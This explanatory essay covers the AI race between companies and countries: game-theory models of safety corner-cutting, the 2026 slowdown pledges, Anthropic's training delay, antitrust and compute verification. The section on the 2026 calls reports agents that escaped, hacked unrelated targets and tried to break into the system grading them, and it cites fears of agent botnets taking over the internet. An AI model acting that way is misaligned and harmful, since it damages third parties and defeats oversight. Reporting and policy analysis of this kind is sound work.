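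Governments can also change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a guaranteed penalty for racing worth a quarter of the prize would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. A penalty above 34% of the prize would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation and liability explain why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't compete by skipping safety tests.

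The American nuclear and chemical industries have both tried to regulate themselves. Experts generally consider the nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, possibly because a government regulator can impose sanctions on nuclear plants. If that explanation is right, AI companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises when a regulator can punish those who break them.

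### How much safety would racers give up?

In practice, developers also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

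A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the team's enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

If two teams know nothing about either team's capability, each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But half the time it would have won anyway, in which case the cut only adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *se*/*μ* = ½, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

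Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for more teams and for teams with more information. With *μ* = 1, they give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
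| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, partly because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by cutting safety. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

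Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind will take more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut its own safety precautions to stay ahead.

People behave somewhat like this in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took their opponent's last move into account and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. In one such game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe move raises the company's chance of losing everything at the end. A reckless player endangers only itself, so the game can't show what people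 would do if a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

The percentages from Armstrong and colleagues' model aren't forecasts. In the model, a team with *e* = 1 considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success, which is a strange assumption if the disaster is human extinction. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't make an agreement or respond when a rival breaks it.

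### Models from 2026

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the companies' top speed, and a disaster can happen only when the leading company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at rate *β*.

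Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a full race as a single rate of disaster, and the outcome depends on that rate. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, perpetual racing isn't stable, but an arrangement in which they pace themselves is. Between these cutoffs, both are stable, as in the stag hunt.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety knowledge advancing at half the top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advanced at nine-tenths of the top speed, they would be 0.1 and 0.2. Besides preventing accidents, faster safety research reduces what a company gives up by waiting, so companies can agree to pace themselves even when the danger is much lower.

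In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness usually helps. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the rival can respond soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model could respond to what they learned only by giving up safety. Real companies can threaten to resume racing if a rival cheats, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether an agreement would last.

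Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, the estimated time rises to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If the laboratories instead had to use a quarter of their computing power for safety but could still choose their own speed, the estimated chance is about 54%.

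Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the model so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The results therefore can't show how dangerous the real race is, but they are more useful for explaining why laboratories might go much faster than is good for them. Each wants the prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Averaging two methods, Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

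The model also suggests that half-measures achieve little. Computing power keeps growing, so a laboratory that halves the share it spends on making AI more capable delays the end of this period by only about four months. If one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord of September 2026 lets companies choose their own speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

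### Checking that rivals comply

The philosophy teacher who described the race as a stag hunt thinks verification and assurance are the hard part. An inspector could measure how much computing power a company uses for training, or test its unreleased models. But better research methods can speed up progress without more computing power, and a company may not want to show inspectors methods that a competitor would want to copy.

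Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as staff from the testing group METR, inside companies could shorten how long progress stays hidden. In the stag hunt, this could be enough for rivals to slow down together, because a company that is sure its rival is holding back will want to do the same. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, a company that knows its rival is holding back still gains by racing, so an agreement also needs penalties or a credible threat of retaliation.

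### New entrants and investors

Each additional company makes restraint harder to sustain. If *n* companies share the prize equally when they all hold back, the threshold becomes *q*₁ ≥ (*n* − 1)/(*n*(1 + *L*)). With *L* = 4, it rises from 10% for two companies to 13% for three and 17% for six, because each company gives up a smaller share by racing alone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that when more companies divide the same resources, they spend more on speed and less on safety. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off, as in the stag hunt's worst outcome.

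An agreement among today's leaders could also fail because someone else catches up while they wait. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all once newcomers. The cost of training a leading model keeps out most would-be entrants, but not large companies or governments. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, with no meaningful regulation of either. American companies that agreed to slow down would still have to worry about Chinese ones.

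Investors may make companies less cautious. In the game, *L* is the company's own loss, which may be far smaller than humanity's. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and Askell and colleagues warn that companies may therefore give too little weight to the largest disasters. If a company has nothing to lose except the prize, *L* is 0 and mutual restraint requires a 50% risk of catastrophe. The people who run companies would lose much more than money. Askell and colleagues don't believe companies care only about profit, and they warn that treating companies as if they did could push them in that direction.

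But an executive who wants to slow down still needs money and staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of a lack of candour. Investors pressed for his return, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board hadn't asked the company to slow down, so this wasn't a direct test, but it suggests that a board can't impose much restraint if investors and employees disagree.

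### Competition law

Competition law normally prevents rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because such agreements hurt customers. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. On 18 September, four subscribers sued the four men's companies on behalf of everyone who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, arguing that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

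Huamani notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. But a company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff in both versions of the game.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought companies could start work without waiting for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in a speech that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies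 from competitors as well as protect the public from AI.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance could help. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert doubted that the law allows safety benefits to make up for reduced competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures, and the court rejected that defence.

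Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. This is most plausible for sharing test results or research on controlling AI. An agreement about the pace of development is legally much riskier, although pace matters most in Gan's model.

Competition law is a less serious obstacle if the government limits how fast companies can develop AI. A company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its rivals, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation. But the companies would need to persuade a government that has so far preferred faster development.

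### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Suppose that one company in the two-company game believes the high risk estimates and its rival believes the low ones. The sceptical company will race whatever its rival does. If the worried company knows this, it expects a payoff of −0.48 from holding back and −0.31 from racing, so it races too. One sceptical company can therefore stop the others from holding back, even if they are all convinced that the risks are high.

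The leaders of the main American companies all seem to take the danger seriously. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis "probably non-negligible". With *L* = 4, the threshold is 10%, so these views could fall on either side of it. The leaders may also disagree about how much of the risk comes from racing, which matters more than the total risk.

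Developers also can't be sure that their rivals mean what they say. A company that is behind may call for a pause so that it can catch up, and a leader may support rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year. He may have been sincere both times, but a rival who had paused because he signed would have regretted it.

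### Do warnings speed up the race?

Some people argue that warnings about AI make the problem worse. A machine that could take over the world would be extraordinarily powerful, so some people who hear the warning will want to own it.

This can happen in the two-company game. Suppose a warning raises the perceived risks from 5% and 8% to 12% and 18%, which should make restraint possible. If the same warning also makes the companies think the prize is twice as large, while their view of the loss stays the same, *L* falls from 4 to 2. The threshold for restraint then rises from 10% to about 17%, and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma, racing even though they see more risk than before.

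The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI give the argument some support. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, in 2010 through a conference co-organised by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, which was already warning about superintelligence. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk, who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and was alarmed by Google's lead, helped found OpenAI in 2015. Altman had written to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic.

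Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI, which fits the history, though he may also have been teasing an opponent.

It is harder to say how much later the race would have started without the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and Google researchers invented the design behind modern language models in 2017. Neither group was trying to win a race to superintelligence that Yudkowsky or Bostrom had described. The warnings probably brought forward the founding of companies that aimed explicitly at human-level AI, but the underlying technology would have advanced anyway.

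Governments also talk about winning. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. In a 2024 essay quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that if the American and Chinese governments believed in AGI enough to fear it, they would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake. This is the strongest version of the worry, because it implies that governments can't learn how dangerous AGI is without also learning how much they could gain from it.

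But governments can become interested in AI without being warned about its dangers. China announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, shortly after a DeepMind program beat the world's best Go player. People who dismiss the danger can still want to win. Donald Trump, for example, rejected the industry's calls for restraint while insisting on beating China.

The argument against warning people about AI is also much weaker now than it would have been in 2010. Few investors had thought about human-level AI then, so a warning could have alerted them to its value as well as its danger. Since ChatGPT, every large technology company has known that AI could be extremely valuable. They would learn little about that from another warning, but it could still change how dangerous they think AI is. Silence wouldn't end the race either, because companies that see only a small risk have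 no reason to hold back.

The emphasis of a warning probably matters too. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a forum post, recommends that advocates stress both the disadvantages of racing and the advantages of international cooperation. If people hear mainly that China would use superintelligence to dominate them, racing looks more attractive relative to holding back alone. Winning looks less valuable if they hear that nobody, including whoever builds superintelligence first, knows how to control it.

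## Have rival companies and countries managed to slow down?

Some companies have delayed or abandoned particular models, but no rival companies have slowed down together, and neither have the United States and China. The clearest example of restraint so far came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters who modelled the delay estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

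### Earlier promises to pause

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises to stop racing. In its 2018 charter, it said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets that description, and has never said that one does.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company says was the first of its kind. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, strengthen safeguards as those abilities grew, and stop training more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready.

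A company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals. To avoid this, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggested that developers pause together. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the other developers, who would pause theirs too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions. The leading companies never adopted the scheme.

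At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, each promised to say what level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. These promises required no coordination. Each company set its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it.

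Some companies later loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't, though it would still delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone.

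The companies mostly kept the less demanding parts of these policies, such as testing models and adding safeguards before release. None announced before 2026 that it had stopped training a model because of its policy. Kaplan's reasoning is sensible for a company in a race, but Anthropic dropped its promise without having paused under it, so rivals have less reason to trust the next such promise.

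### The calls to slow down in 2026

According to Philstar (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". Anthropic thought a real pause would require companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

The US government then restricted or delayed access to leading models twice in about five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These measures affected who could use the models, so they didn't necessarily slow the research behind them. In July, OpenAI stopped training the model whose agent had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, according to Semafor. No rival is publicly known to have paused with it, although Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have required rivals to do so.

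That month's employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had unusually senior support. Notebookcheck lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. But the signatories didn't promise to slow down themselves.

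On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

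Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

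He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its promises, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
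3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let evaluators confirm that they had. He wasn't proposing to halt training.

Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. He argued that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about technical research, but extra time could also have gone into laws, computer security and ways of checking on rivals, which take years to develop and can be worked on without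 a dangerous model.

### How the other companies responded

Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had published his own proposal for third-party testing in July, joined in "more cautiously", according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, though some technology executives objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own (*Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, Huamani, 2026).

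Meta had been divided since July. While its chief scientist was signing the employees' statement, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in The Wall Street Journal that a handful of organisations shouldn't have superintelligence to themselves. Semafor reports that he was also surprised by how much of the debate was about doom. Donald Trump was also dismissive, saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

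The companies that agreed in September did not announce a common limit on speed, and the White House accord they signed later that month doesn't contain one either. Without such a limit, a company gives up very little by endorsing a slower pace for everyone.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was more concrete. Amodei said in the second of his essays that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier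 model before using that model for research on making models more capable.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay and said he would extend it if necessary. He considered a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved over 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

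Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Another reader replied that someone at Anthropic would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could resolve the question if Anthropic let them publish the training schedule from before the delay.

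### Why six weeks becomes three days

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate is slightly too low, but it would have to be badly wrong for the true figure to approach six weeks.

The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed the training run but didn't stop its research. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they find in November and December, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

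A rough calculation, much simpler than the project's model, shows how this could happen. If the new AI model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than its current one does, getting it 42 days late would set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would set it back by 21 days.

Waiting before using each new model for research does more, because the delay recurs with every model. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.)

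| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

The delay to superintelligence is more than twice as long as the wait. Each new model starts helping with research later, which delays its successor too, and these delays add up over several generations. Researchers can keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse, so the delays add up more slowly than they would if research stopped.

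Since both sets of estimates come from the same model, their similarity doesn't show that they are right. Lifland says his figures are medians of wide ranges. They also assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures comes close to providing that much time.

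The six weeks may still be valuable for another reason, which the model leaves out because it measures only calendar time. If Anthropic uses them to prevent the theft of its next AI system, a less careful organisation will have one less way to catch up.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki made a different proposal in November. He suggested that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

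exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

To show why limits were needed, Pachocki published the results of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The acceleration began around February, before the autumn's promises, so it can't show whether they have worked, but it shows how much a slowdown would have to overcome. Results on other kinds of text might differ.

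Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal but pointed out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

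Companies could also cheat the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any word containing the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot this immediately, but there may be subtler tricks. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using, and a company that then broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit is worth having, because it would give companies a shared standard that they could improve.

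### Should a leading company set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him in charge of the slowdown. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the second essay appeared.

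Karpf's most specific objection is to the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside much better-paid employees with the same skills, and might well apply to join them. Karpf thinks the arrangement resembles the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

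Amodei answers the general objection by arguing that a leading company can get others to improve their safety practices. He asks people who turn down other companies for Anthropic to tell those companies which safety practice influenced their choice, and says the companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this practice but points out that Anthropic also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence by staying ahead. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

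Amodei's second essay, which appeared after Karpf wrote, contains a better answer to him. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block both public releases and internal use of dangerous models, and that leaves states free to pass stronger laws. Anthropic would then no longer be judging the safety of its own models. But Karpf still has reason to be suspicious, because Amodei presented a joint slowdown as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

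### What China has said and done

Chinese leaders have discussed severe AI risk for several years. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems to monitor them, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a new version of its AI safety framework, which covers loss of control.

Some of China's most respected scientists have gone further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, met Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists in Beijing. They agreed on "red lines" that AI should never cross. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

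In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments on matters such as testing and transparency. But no leading Chinese developer is known to have paused a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Several publish their models' weights, which nobody can take back if a model turns out to be dangerous.

The Chinese government also wants AI to spread quickly. In August 2025 it announced a target for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Xi can want both faster adoption of ordinary AI and controls on its extreme forms, so the target doesn't prove that the warnings are empty. But given the target, the warnings alone are weak evidence of what China would give up.

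### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and had no means of verification, but each side had an obvious interest in keeping it. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, the two governments negotiated mainly over tariffs, chips and rare minerals.

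According to Amodei, the White House took steps during a state visit in September 2026 to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could stop each government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It wouldn't limit what either country builds, and it would work only if officials were willing to admit to an accident.

The two countries also have a dialogue on AI. The American think tank IFP wants them to use it to write guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This aim is modest, but it doesn't require either country to trust the other yet.

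*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project described by Semafor, calls for the United States and China to temporarily pause frontier research together. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

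### The summits after Bletchley

The international summits focused less on extreme risk after Bletchley. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part but didn't sign that statement. Several governments also agreed to link their safety institutes.

The French hosts named the February 2025 Paris summit the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and access. China signed the final statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told delegates that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. Anthropic was pleased that so many companies had committed to safety plans, but wanted governments to enforce transparency about them.

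At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, dozens of countries, this time including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt largely with spreading AI's benefits. The initiatives attached to it were voluntary. Rivals now find it easier to agree at the AI summits, partly because they are asked to do less. After four summits, no country is legally required to slow AI development.

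### China's shortage of chips

China has fewer advanced AI chips than the United States, mainly because of American export controls. People use this fact to argue both for slowing down and against it.

The argument for slowing down is that America can do so without falling behind China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that if China can't get enough chips to close that gap quickly, American companies can use some of their lead to work on safety. He therefore wants to slow down and tighten export controls at the same time. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that access to chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra (2025)).

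Others argue that a lead is too valuable to give up by slowing down. Anthropic itself has written that democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage (Anthropic). China is building up its own chip industry, and its developers can learn from American models or steal them. The lead also depends on export policy, which can change quickly. The same month that Chhabra testified, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China.

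The strength of the first argument depends on how much time safety research needs. If Amodei's "extra year or two" is enough, a lead of 6 to 12 months covers between a quarter and all of that time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, in which case no plausible lead is long enough and some kind of agreement with China is essential.

Export controls may make that agreement harder to reach. China would be reluctant to accept equal limits on future growth if they left America with far more chips. But a country that expects to lose a race has more to gain from stopping it. An American offer to relax some controls in return for inspections would test which of these matters more to China, though it would also reduce America's lead.

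### What a checkable agreement would need

An agreement to slow down has to limit something inspectors can measure, and most proposals would limit computing power. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of electricity.

MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a registered, monitored site, and would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in practice, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach that limit. Someone with a group small enough to avoid registration could therefore do very little in secret unless they linked many such groups together.

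Inspectors would first need to find the chips. They could record each one as it left the factory and later check that it was still where its owner said. For example, a trusted computer nearby could send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the computer. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills on chip exports that Amodei supports, would require some way of confirming the location of exported chips. But China also makes its own chips, so a treaty would need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

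They would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that developers keep regular copies of a model during training. Inspectors could pick a stretch at random, repeat the calculations and check that they led from one copy to the next. This would let them verify the training a company had declared, and the chip records would help them find any training it had left out. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect from outside because much of it consists of generating text, as a chatbot does for customers.

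A fixed limit on computing would also weaken over time. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, then in two years a developer could do within the limit what would take eight times the limit today. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well, and research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

Waiting periods would be easier to check. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the auditor could later confirm that the company was using the version it had filed and had waited long enough. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The auditor would still need enough access to notice a version the company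 hadn't filed.

Countries also disagree about who should do the inspecting. Amodei would begin with the democracies, but the Toda Peace Institute argues that risks on the scale he describes need an authority with wider legitimacy. It wants the UN General Assembly to start negotiations on verification, drawing on decades of arms control between rivals. A UN process would give a voice to countries that built none of the technology but could suffer from an AI disaster. But it would probably be slow, and the United States and China have most of the computing power. An agreement between those two could start sooner and admit others later, much as Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals without waiting for the other nuclear powers.
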